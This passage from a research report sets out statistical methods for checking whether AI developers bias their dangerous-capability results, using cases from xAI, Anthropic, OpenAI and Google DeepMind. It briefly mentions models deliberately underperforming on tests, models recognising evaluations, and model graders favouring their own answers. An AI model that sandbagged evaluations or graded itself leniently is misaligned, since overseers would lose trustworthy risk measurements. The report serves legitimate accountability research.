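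The resulting verdicts are hard to analyse statistically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates one danger as "very low", two as "very low but not negligible" and one as low with substantial uncertainty. These ratings can be ranked, but the distance between "very low" and "low" can't be measured. Other verdicts rely on comparisons with another model. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that risks from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low partly because it was no more capable than Mythos Preview, so any mistake about Mythos Preview could also affect the verdict on Opus 4.8.

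Wording can also decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. The upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons then covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make new weapons. Anthropic conceded that this wording, read literally, already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make experts more productive in general. It interpreted the threshold as requiring help closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that the model fell short. That interpretation may be closer to the danger the company had in mind, but another careful reader could apply the literal wording to the same scores and reach the opposite conclusion.

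*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the upper threshold now matters most, because Anthropic already treats several of its models as past the lower one. The review urges the company to develop new tests for the upper threshold with outside organisations and to commission independent risk assessments. New tests would help a study of bunching only if Anthropic set their limits in advance and kept reporting scores after models had passed those limits.

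## Tracking changes to thresholds and test methods

A clustering test only works if the limit and the method of measuring the score stay the same. When a developer changes either one, or drops the limit, an investigator can usually find and date the change using published documents. Medical researchers have already tried tracking such changes in clinical trials.

### The COMPare project

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers register the outcomes they plan to measure, such as deaths within a year. If the results disappoint, they may be tempted to report other outcomes instead. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked for this in the COMPare project. They compared the papers for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with each trial's registry entry or a protocol that predated the trial. They recorded which planned outcomes each paper reported,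 which it left out, and which new ones it added without disclosure.

On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones, and added about five undeclared outcomes each. The COMPare team sent correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Editors at one journal objected that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice. COMPare allowed for this by counting a change as misreporting only if the paper didn't declare it.

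The same check can be applied to AI developers by comparing the safety framework, in place of the registry entry, with the system card, in place of the paper. In the framework it adopted in December 2025, xAI (2025) listed four tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, including BioLP-bench, in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. xAI left BioLP-bench out of the Grok 4.20 card without comment. The framework also required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Grok 4.1 card gives miss rates for the filter that blocks such questions, but in the Grok 4.20 card xAI wrote only that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests. xAI had reserved the right to revise its list of tests, so it broke no promise by dropping BioLP-bench. COMPare would still have recorded both the BioLP-bench result and the rate for restricted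 questions as planned and missing.

Trial registries keep dated copies of every entry, but outsiders have to archive AI developers' documents themselves. xAI's original model card for Grok 4 named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester of the model's hacking skills. The name disappeared within about two days, but the card was still dated 20 August.

### Coding and dating each change

An investigator can adapt COMPare's method to safety frameworks in five steps:

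1. Collect the archived versions of the framework, including drafts, with the date each took effect.
2. Compare consecutive versions by computer and give each changed rule its own row. Some developers publish a "redline", a copy with the changes marked, but the investigator should still run the comparison.
3. Have two people code each change as stricter, looser or neutral, without seeing the dates or the names of recent models.
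4. Record whether the developer announced the change and what reason it gave.
5. Find the nearest test result or release that bears on the changed rule.

A change is looser if some model would have triggered action under the old text but not under the new one, and stricter if the reverse is true. If a change is both, the coders should split it. This definition also covers changes to tests, so a new grading rule that lowers a dangerous-capability score is looser even if the threshold stays the same.

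Developers see their results before the public does, so a threshold or test method that changes a week before a release probably changed after the developer saw at least some of the scores. Investigators should therefore look for changes both before and after the publication date, for example within 60 days of it.

### A permutation test on dates

A permutation test can then help check whether looser changes fall close to near-crossings more often than chance would produce. It keeps the same changes and dates but randomly reassigns the dates among the changes many times. If few of these reassignments put at least as many looser changes close to a near-crossing as the real record does, chance is a poor explanation.

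For small records there is an exact formula. Suppose a developer made N changes, of which L were looser and K fell near a near-crossing. If x of the looser changes fell near one, the probability of at least that many by chance is

P = Σ C(K, j) × C(N − K, L − j) / C(N, L), summed over j from x upwards,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

For example, a developer might make 12 changes, of which 5 loosen a threshold or test method and 6 come around the time a result nearly crosses a threshold. If 4 of the 5 looser changes are among those 6, the probability P of at least that much overlap by chance is 96/792, or about 12%, which is weak evidence of bias. If all 5 are, P is 6/792, or about 0.8%.

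Shuffling the dates among real changes is better than comparing those changes with random days of the year. Companies tend to revise their documents around launches, so even changes that make the rules stricter will fall close to test results. Changes that share a date should stay together in the shuffle, because they come from one decision. An investigator who pools several developers should shuffle dates only within each company.

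### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI is a useful case because it set a rare numerical limit and then changed both the test and the rule. The test, MASK, measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same thing neutrally. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it.

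In February 2025, xAI (2025) issued a draft framework and promised an update within three months, but the final version took six months. In that version, xAI (2025) made a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK a condition for deploying a model. The framework and the model card that gave Grok 4's score are both dated 20 August 2025, so an outsider can't tell whether xAI chose the limit before seeing the score.

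| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | MASK | 0.43 | Below 0.5 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | MASK | 0.72 | Below 0.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | MASK | 0.47 with reasoning, 0.63 without | Below 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | MASK | 0.49 with reasoning, 0.46 without | Below 0.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | "Modified version" of MASK | 0.27 | Below 0.5 |
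| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.0067 | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.019 | None |

Grok 4.1's MASK score of 0.49 is just below the limit of 0.5. xAI describes MASK as having 1,000 questions, so the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51/1000), or 1.6 percentage points, and the score is 0.6 standard errors below the limit. A model whose true lie rate was exactly 0.5 would score 0.49 or lower about 27% of the time.

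xAI did not hide scores above the limit. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the framework, the company reported a rate of 71.9% and released the model anyway. It explained that it expected people to use the model for coding, not as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The sentence that set the limit had no exception for coding models. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports another score over the limit, 0.63 with reasoning switched off, without mentioning the limit at all. An instruction to be truthful reduced the model's rates to 0.21 with reasoning and 0.54 without. xAI could have made 0.21 its headline figure, but it listed the less flattering 0.47 because the released product didn't include the instruction.

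These cards make deliberate concealment in 2025 unlikely. They also show that the limit did little to constrain xAI, so the company would have had less reason to manipulate a score. Six weeks after a score nearly crossed the limit, xAI rewrote its framework to comply with a new California law. It kept the wording of the MASK limit unchanged, although this would have been a convenient time to drop the limit.

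xAI then changed the test. In April 2026, it reported a rate of 0.27 for Grok 4.20 on "a modified version" of MASK and listed Grok 4's rate as 0.43, the same figure as before. It didn't explain the modification or say whether it had re-tested Grok 4. If it hadn't, the two rates come from different tests and don't support the claim that Grok 4.20 is "significantly more honest." The modification could have hidden a threshold crossing only if Grok 4.20 would have scored at least 0.50 on the original test, 0.23 more than its published score.

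xAI dropped the limit soon afterwards. Its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 mentions neither MASK nor any other numerical limit, and it includes no changelog (xAI, 2026). Parts of the new text are stricter, since xAI added harmful manipulation to its main risks, promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, and made an acceptable level of risk a condition of release. But what counts as "acceptable" is now a matter of judgement, so outsiders can no longer check a release against a number. The framework repeatedly cites the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which may be why xAI rewrote it.

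Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5's rate was 0.67%, which xAI called "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives the next model's rate as 1.90%. This is a corrected figure that xAI published five days after release, without listing the old one. The card also places Grok 4.6 below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge, but the June framework contains no figures for such a comparison.

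The old grading could count a model's answer as a lie when the model was playing a zoo's salesman and not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. That flaw is a good explanation for the new grading, but it doesn't explain why xAI dropped the limit, because xAI could have set a new one for the better test. If the new grading is sound, though, dropping the limit gained xAI little, since both later models would have passed the old limit easily.

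xAI could settle most of this by grading one model's answers under both rules. Suppose b answers count as lies only under the old rule and c only under the new one, out of n. The new rule then lowers the rate by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If 100 of Grok 4.1's 1,000 answers stopped counting as lies and no others started to, its lie rate would fall by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of just under 1 point. Anthropic's two sets of scores on its virology image questions allow this kind of comparison. xAI's published scores don't allow it between MASK, the modified version and MASK-Rectified.

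### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic makes changes to its policy much easier to track by listing every version since 2023 with its date and a summary of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). Since 2025, it has also published redlines for most versions. The table gives one main change from each revision.

| Version | In force | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
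| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the required pause, adds regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Narrows the meaning of "doubling" AI progress | Neutral or looser |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's oversight trust request outside reviews | Stricter |
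| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Neutral or looser |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewords the threshold for AI research | Unclear |

The May 2025 change had the most awkward timing, because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. Anthropic had required its ASL-3 security to protect a model from theft by insiders, except those working for the most sophisticated states. Version 2.2 also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which covered employees with access to systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

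Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that theft adds little to the danger ASL-3 was meant to address, amateurs getting help with weapons. One objection is that a stolen model could spread widely, whatever the thief's motive. Another is that outsiders can't judge how much protection Anthropic gave up, because they don't know how many employees have this kind of access. The worst explanation for the timing is that Anthropic's security fell short of the old text and it changed the text to fit. It may instead have met the old standard with temporary measures, or realised while preparing for the launch that the old wording required more than the danger justified. A dated security assessment could show which of these happened, but Anthropic hasn't published one. The company had also chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, so it was relaxing a standard it might have argued it didn't yet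 need.

Version 3.0 made a much larger change by dropping the commitment to pause that GovAI traces to the original policy, though Anthropic later added a reminder that it remains free to pause. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like.

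Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, fix the policy's shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent. It also argued that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, the world could end up less safe. That argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it adopted the commitment and its models were much further from triggering it.

Whether two later revisions loosened the policy depends on how one reads the old text. Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Productivity could double well before progress does, so anyone who had read the old threshold as referring to productivity would call the new one looser. Anthropic said the revision didn't significantly change the policy.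 Five days later, it published the Claude Mythos Preview card, which included the concession about the literal wording of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Seven weeks after that, it reworded this threshold in version 3.3. The new wording was looser than the literal meaning of the old text but close to the interpretation Anthropic had already applied.

The result of the permutation test depends heavily on these judgements. All eight revisions fell within 60 days of a model release, because Anthropic releases models so often. Shuffling the dates would therefore give the same count every time, so P would be 100%. A better test checks whether looser changes concentrated on "live" rules, meaning rules that a model had come close to triggering or that Anthropic had just broken or was about to apply. Leaving version 3.4 aside, versions 2.0, 2.2, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3 changed a live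 rule, and the two stricter revisions did not. If coders call all five looser, P is 1/21, or about 5%. If they accept Anthropic's view that versions 3.1 and 3.3 were neutral, P rises to 10/35, or 29%. Version 3.4 also changed a live rule, and including it would change the 5% to 4% if it counts as looser or 11% if it counts as stricter. None of these figures comes from blind coding, so they only illustrate how sensitive the test is.

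Later events weaken the case for bias. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself did not appear to meet the threshold. If Anthropic had reworded the threshold to avoid ever reaching it, it is unlikely to have announced four months later, based on a forecast, that it had done so. However, the filing was a prospectus, and Anthropic may have had other motives for the announcement. Companies preparing to sell shares have legal reasons to disclose risks generously, and some investors may find rapid AI progress attractive.

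### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released its models o3 and o4-mini. The new version was looser in two ways. First, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would deal with it through other policies. It had rated several earlier models "Medium" for persuasion, one level below "High". Second, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions including a public statement that it had made the adjustment. OpenAI also named new risks to investigate, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests.

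A later dispute concerned wording that OpenAI had not changed. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, OpenAI judged the model to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected models to cross it "in the near future". In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it did not believe this one could. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

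OpenAI predicted that the threshold would be crossed and then announced the crossing, so there is little sign that it adjusted the threshold. The dispute was over what the framework required after the crossing. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed this, because the text did not change. An investigator should also record each developer's stated interpretation of a rule, with its date, and check whether the developer stated it before it affected a model. A clarification that settles the question in the developer's favour should count as loosening the rule if a careful reader could have understood the old text differently.

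Google DeepMind's revisions mostly add rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk similar to the one OpenAI had stopped tracking five months earlier. It also described its risk assessments in more detail and "sharpened" the definitions of its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, to single out the threats that need the strictest handling. Sharpening a definition can narrow it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks earlier that year, so coders should compare the old and new wording of the critical capability level for cyberattacks with particular care. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. This change counts as stricter because more levels require the company to make more decisions that outsiders can check.

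*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored developers' frameworks against good practice in risk management. It found that some developers had weakened commitments without clearly justifying the change. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Such vague wording limits what comparing versions of a framework can reveal, because a company can change what it means by "acceptable" without editing the document.

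### Why learning looks like bias

Honest developers would also revise their rules after a model nearly crosses a threshold. Nobody has much reason to examine a threshold while every model is far below it. When a model gets close, staff have to apply the rule for the first time, and they discover that a term is ambiguous or that a test measures the wrong thing.

For example, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, after its first year under its policy, that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It explained that the extra time had allowed better elicitation, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A company that wanted to excuse a missed deadline would have done the same. The explanation is still believable, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and Anthropic admitted in the same review that some of its tests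 had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

Honest learning can also favour looser rules. Staff are likely to notice a rule that is too strict, because it causes problems such as holding up a release they believe is safe, but they may not notice when a lenient rule lets a model through. Suppose that half of a company's flawed rules are too strict and half are too lenient, and that staff notice and correct 80% of the strict ones but only 20% of the lenient ones. Four out of five corrections will then loosen a rule, even if everyone is honest. A low value of P in the permutation test is evidence against coincidence, but it can't distinguish honest learning from bias.

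Other evidence can help show whether a developer changed a rule because it learned something. A developer that is learning should be willing to report a new model's result under both the old rule and the new one at least once, because the comparison supports its case for the change. It should also tighten some rules when that puts it at a disadvantage, not only when the stricter rule concerns a distant danger. It should apply its reasons to past results as well. If role-play makes a MASK score of 0.49 misleading, it also makes Grok 4's 0.43 misleading, but xAI continued to print that figure without a warning.

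Developers could remove much of the ambiguity by delaying looser rules. xAI's February 2025 draft was to apply only to models not yet in development, which exempted every model the company was then building. The same delay would be useful if it covered only relaxations, with stricter thresholds applying immediately. A looser threshold would first apply to a model whose training had not yet begun, so that model's test results could not have influenced the threshold.

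## Comparing developers on the same tests

Rivals' results on the same public test can show whether a developer's scores are low for models of that strength, which the developer's change log can't. The pattern to look for is models that keep up with rivals on coding, science and office work but score well below them on tests of dangerous skills.

A mismatch justifies a closer look but doesn't prove bias. The developer may have elicited the dangerous skills poorly or picked the lowest of several scores, but it may also have used a harder version of the test or kept dangerous material out of the training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, lists research on filtering training data to make models safer. A filter that removed dangerous knowledge would lower dangerous-capability scores without any bias in the reporting.

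### The shared tests

Four public tests are especially useful for such comparisons:

- **WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy):** multiple-choice questions about sensitive knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
- **Virology Capabilities Test (VCT):** questions, many with images, about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses.
- **LAB-Bench:** questions about practical biology research, such as following protocols and planning cloning experiments. FigQA and CloningScenarios are parts of it.
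- **CyBench:** 40 hacking tasks.

A comparison works only on a test where strong models still get different scores. In its August 2026 card, xAI reports results for two successive models, which give a rough idea of the tests where scores still differ.

| Test | Grok 4.5 (%) | Grok 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 83.2 | 90.1 |
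| LAB-Bench, practical multiple choice | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA with open answers | 87.0 | 79.6 |
| VCT | 65.5 | 67.4 |

Scores on the biology part of WMDP are already near the maximum, so it now provides little information about strong models. VCT has the most room for higher scores. LAB-Bench still separates the two models, but each scores higher on some parts. The stronger model's lower score on ProtocolQA looks odd, but the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors on a test of 100 questions. CyBench has too few tasks to separate similar models. At Grok 4's score of 0.43, its standard error is about 8 percentage points. xAI's August card omits CyBench and reports newer hacking tests instead.

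### Scores from current system cards

CyberGym, one of those newer tests, requires a model to reproduce known software flaws. The table combines CyberGym scores from xAI's card with recent virology scores from xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's virology questions with images appear to be a version of VCT.

| Test | Model | Score (%) | Probable tester | Known differences in setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
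| VCT | Grok 4.6 | 67.4 | xAI | Grading rule, tools and attempts not stated |
| VCT | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58 | Anthropic | Anthropic has updated its questions |
| VCT | Claude Opus 5 | 55 | Anthropic | Updated questions; 59% on the old ones |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | OpenAI | Maximum reasoning effort |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5 | 81.8 | OpenAI | "xhigh" effort |
| CyberGym | Grok 4.6 | 79.7 | xAI | "High" effort, xAI's own agent software |
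| CyberGym | Grok 4.5 | 79.0 | xAI | "High" effort, xAI's own agent software |
| CyberGym | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | Anthropic | Maximum effort |

The CyberGym scores show no obvious mismatch. Grok 4.6 is 3.9 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but it beats Sol on three of the six coding tests in the same card and loses on the other three.

The investigator's table should note the effort settings. xAI lists scores at "xhigh", a setting above "high", for five of the tests it uses to advertise Grok 4.6, but for none of the dangerous-capability tests. Where xAI reports both settings, scores were 0.6 to 7.0 points higher at xhigh, so using xhigh might have closed some of the gap on CyberGym. xAI may not have chosen to use different settings for the two groups of tests, because other companies ran all five tests that have xhigh scores.

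Grok 4.6 beats Claude Opus 5 by 12 points on virology, but Opus 5 scores higher on 10 of the 15 general tests in xAI's card for which outside companies compared the two models. By the rule above, this mismatch makes Anthropic's score the one to examine. The most likely innocent explanation is a difference in grading. o3's results showed that requiring every correct answer instead of just one can lower a virology score by 15 points. If xAI used the easier format and Anthropic the harder one, that could explain the whole gap. Both companies could settle the question by publishing their grading rules and question lists. The stakes are modest, because Anthropic already treats its strongest models as past the lower biological threshold.

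### When the setup matters more than the model

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how much a single setting can affect scores by reporting GPQA Diamond results for two models with extended reasoning switched on and off.

| Model | With extended reasoning (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.2 | 53.5 |

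Claude leads Qwen by 7.6 points when both models use extended reasoning and by 14.2 when neither does. Extended reasoning raises Qwen's score by 14.7 points, more than either gap, so comparing Qwen with reasoning to Claude without it would put Qwen slightly ahead.

Refusals cause a similar problem. On one of xAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 2 of 29 tasks. xAI excluded those tasks and reported 52.1%. Counting them as failures would have lowered the score to about 48.5%. Refusals matter more on dangerous-capability tests, because developers train models to refuse those requests and add filters to block them. A company that tests a rival's model through the public service may therefore measure the rival's safeguards instead of the model's skills.

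### Separating the tester from the model

A stronger design has several organisations run the same test on the same set of models. Testers differ in leniency, meaning that some get higher scores from every model because they write better prompts or grade more generously. Some models score higher with every tester because they are better. After subtracting both effects, an investigator can see whether a developer treats its own model differently.

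Suppose three companies each test all three companies' models for a dangerous capability.

| Tester | Model A | Model B | Model C | Tester's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 63 | 53 | 58 | 58 |
| Company B | 60 | 41 | 55 | 52 |
| Company C | 57 | 47 | 52 | 52 |
| Model's average | 60 | 47 | 55 | 54 |

For each cell, the investigator calculates

residual = score − tester's average − model's average + overall average.

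For company B's test of its own model, the residual is 41 − 52 − 47 + 54 = −4. The other two companies have residuals of −1 for their own models. Company B's score for its own model is therefore unusually low, even after allowing for a strict tester and a weak model. A negative residual for a company's own model is suspicious on a dangerous-capability test, while a positive one is suspicious on an advertised test.

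The residual understates the bias because the biased score also affects the averages that the formula uses. In this example, Company B's own score is 9 points too low, which pulls those averages down. In a grid of n testers and n models with one biased cell, that cell's residual is only ((n − 1)/n)² of the true bias, which is 44% for three testers and 83% for eleven.

A system card allows a crude version of this comparison if outsiders ran some of the tests. xAI compares Grok 4.6 with Claude Opus 5 on 19 tests and names no outside tester for four of them. Grok leads on three of those four, compared with 5 of the 15 that outsiders ran. Self-favouring would produce a gap in this direction, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. Three of the four are also internal tests, two of them based on xAI's own engineering work, and xAI's models may be better prepared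 for them.

### Models that grade their own answers

Nobody seems to have run a full comparison in which each developer tests its own and every other developer's models for dangerous capabilities. Researchers have run similar comparisons in which AI models grade one another's answers. These are relevant because developers often use a model to grade open-ended answers.

Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had eleven open-weight models answer 300 questions about pictures under 16 different conditions. Each model then graded all 158,400 conversations against reference answers. After subtracting each grader's leniency and each model's average score, the researchers found that every model still graded its own conversations higher, by 2.6 percentage points on average. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, all eleven would be positive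 about once in 2,000 times.

The average gain from self-grading depends heavily on one model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest of the eleven, gained 12.9 points from grading itself, and without it the average falls to about 1.6. Graders differed in leniency by much more than they favored themselves. The strictest gave an average score of 40% and the most generous 72%, a wider gap than between the weakest and strongest models. A developer that changes its grader between two system cards could therefore move a score far more than self-preference would.

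In *Pressure Reveals Character*, a study of how models behave under pressure, Petrova and Burden (2026) found almost no self-preference. Claude Opus 4.5 graded about 450 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5 and scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models. However, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored the Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After adjusting for how each grader used the scale, the researchers estimated the remaining bias at 0.01 points.

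This study tested only whether a Claude grader favours Claude models, so it provides little evidence about other graders. The Claude models may also have had little room to gain. Two of the three scored above 4.6 out of 5 in the full study, and the weakest model gained the most in the eleven-model grid.

The choice of measure may explain more of the disagreement. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then score and rank all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. The scores were less consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other graders did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A grader that is strict with every model can do both, because the score comparison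 doesn't adjust for how lenient each grader is overall. Claude Opus 5 scored its own answers only 0.02 points higher than the other graders did, close to Petrova and Burden's result for an earlier Claude model, but still ranked them almost one place higher.

Hiding the models' names is not enough to prevent self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found it in their main experiment, where the names were hidden, and revealing the names slightly reduced it. The graders may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the rankings don't show which graders were right.

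When a model grades its own answers too generously, the effect on the developer's report depends on the test. On a virology test, the model's dangerous-capability score rises, which is against the developer's interest. But when the model is grading whether its answers to harmful requests were safe, its safeguards look better. xAI uses "a separate grader model" to decide whether Grok refused harmful requests, but its model card doesn't name that model.

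A bias of 2.6 points is about half a standard error on a 100-question test with a score near 50%. On 1,000 questions it would be 1.6 standard errors, because a longer test reduces chance error but not the grader's bias. Using several graders from different developers helps more than adding questions. In the picture study, a majority vote of all eleven graders agreed with human markers on 96.0% of a sample of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single grader.

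### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. This is the closest two leading developers have come to the grid in the published work described here.

OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some of their external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

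OpenAI and Anthropic compared their models' behaviour, not their dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tested whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, make up facts, and scheme. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the tests also covered flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse.

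Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ranked its own models first on every test. OpenAI found that the Claude models did best when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, but that its own o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting attacks on their safeguards. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, and that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often.

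These results can't fill the grid because each company mostly used its own tests. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, since each company knows its own models better. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat particular OpenAI models, which gave Claude an advantage. In another test, an automatic grader put Claude at a disadvantage by making more mistakes on the Claude models, often marking tactful refusals as failures. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that these mistakes explained most of Claude's apparent deficit against o3 and o4-mini.

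Even with identical tests, two companies would be too few. In a two-by-two grid, both diagonal residuals equal

(OO + AA − OA − AO)/4,

where OA is OpenAI's score for Anthropic's model, AO is the reverse, and OO and AA are the companies' scores for their own models. Because the two residuals are always the same, they can't show which company favoured itself. A third tester would make it possible to tell them apart.

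### Copied scores

Many comparison tables contain only scores that each developer reported for its own model. Türkoğlu (2026) reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models in *The novelty exposed*. Only 8 of the developers re-ran all the models they compared against under one setup, while 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Two AI models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. No person has checked the coding yet, though the two models agreed fairly well on these questions.

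A developer's self-reported score is still self-reported when a rival copies it. The same figure in three companies' model cards may come from a single measurement, so an investigator should trace each score to whoever ran the test.

For dangerous-capability tests, copying rivals' published scores can be better than re-running the tests. xAI took rivals' CyberGym scores from the rivals' own model cards, where available, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Re-running the tests through the public services would have given every model the same setup, but refusals could have made the rivals look less capable. A fair comparison requires both a common setup and access to each model without its safeguards, and usually only the model's developer can grant that access.

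### A bias that every developer shares

If every developer understates its dangerous-capability scores by the same amount, the gaps between the scores don't change and no company stands out. This could happen without coordination, because developers borrow methods from one another and face similar pressure to release models.

A full grid would catch some shared biases. If the three companies in the earlier example had each lowered its own model's score by 9 points, each diagonal residual would be −6. But if every tester used prompts that were too weak for every model, or the models recognised the test and underperformed no matter who ran it, all nine scores would fall together and the residuals would not change. Detecting that kind of error requires a tester who tries harder than any of the developers did.

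## Predicting dangerous-capability scores from general ability

Models that are good at science questions tend to be good at coding, mathematics and hacking too, so an investigator can use a model's general ability to predict roughly what it should score on a dangerous-capability test. This gives a numerical estimate of the gap between the expected and reported scores, whereas comparing the model with one or two rivals leaves the investigator to judge by eye whether a gap is large. If the developer reports a score far below the prediction, the gap needs an explanation.

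### Turning ability into a predicted score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the model's general ability from tests that outsiders ran, leaving out the dangerous-capability test in question.
2. Fit a curve that relates scores on that test to ability. Use only other developers' models, so that the scores under suspicion can't influence the prediction.
3. Calculate the predicted score and a prediction interval, a range that should contain an honest new score 95% of the time.
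4. Divide the gap between the reported and predicted scores by the standard error of the prediction. The result is the standardised residual, and a value below about −2 justifies a closer look.

The usual curve is logistic:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Converting each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the curve into a straight line that ordinary regression can fit.

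The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a public measure of general ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses this same curve to combine scores from many benchmarks, even if different models were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The steeper a benchmark's curve, the more an error in the ability estimate changes the predicted score. An increase in ECI from 145 to 150 raises the expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a steep curve, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow one. An uncertainty of 5 points is realistic, since Grok 4's 90% interval runs from 144.6 to 150.0.

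### Worked example: Grok 4 on CyBench

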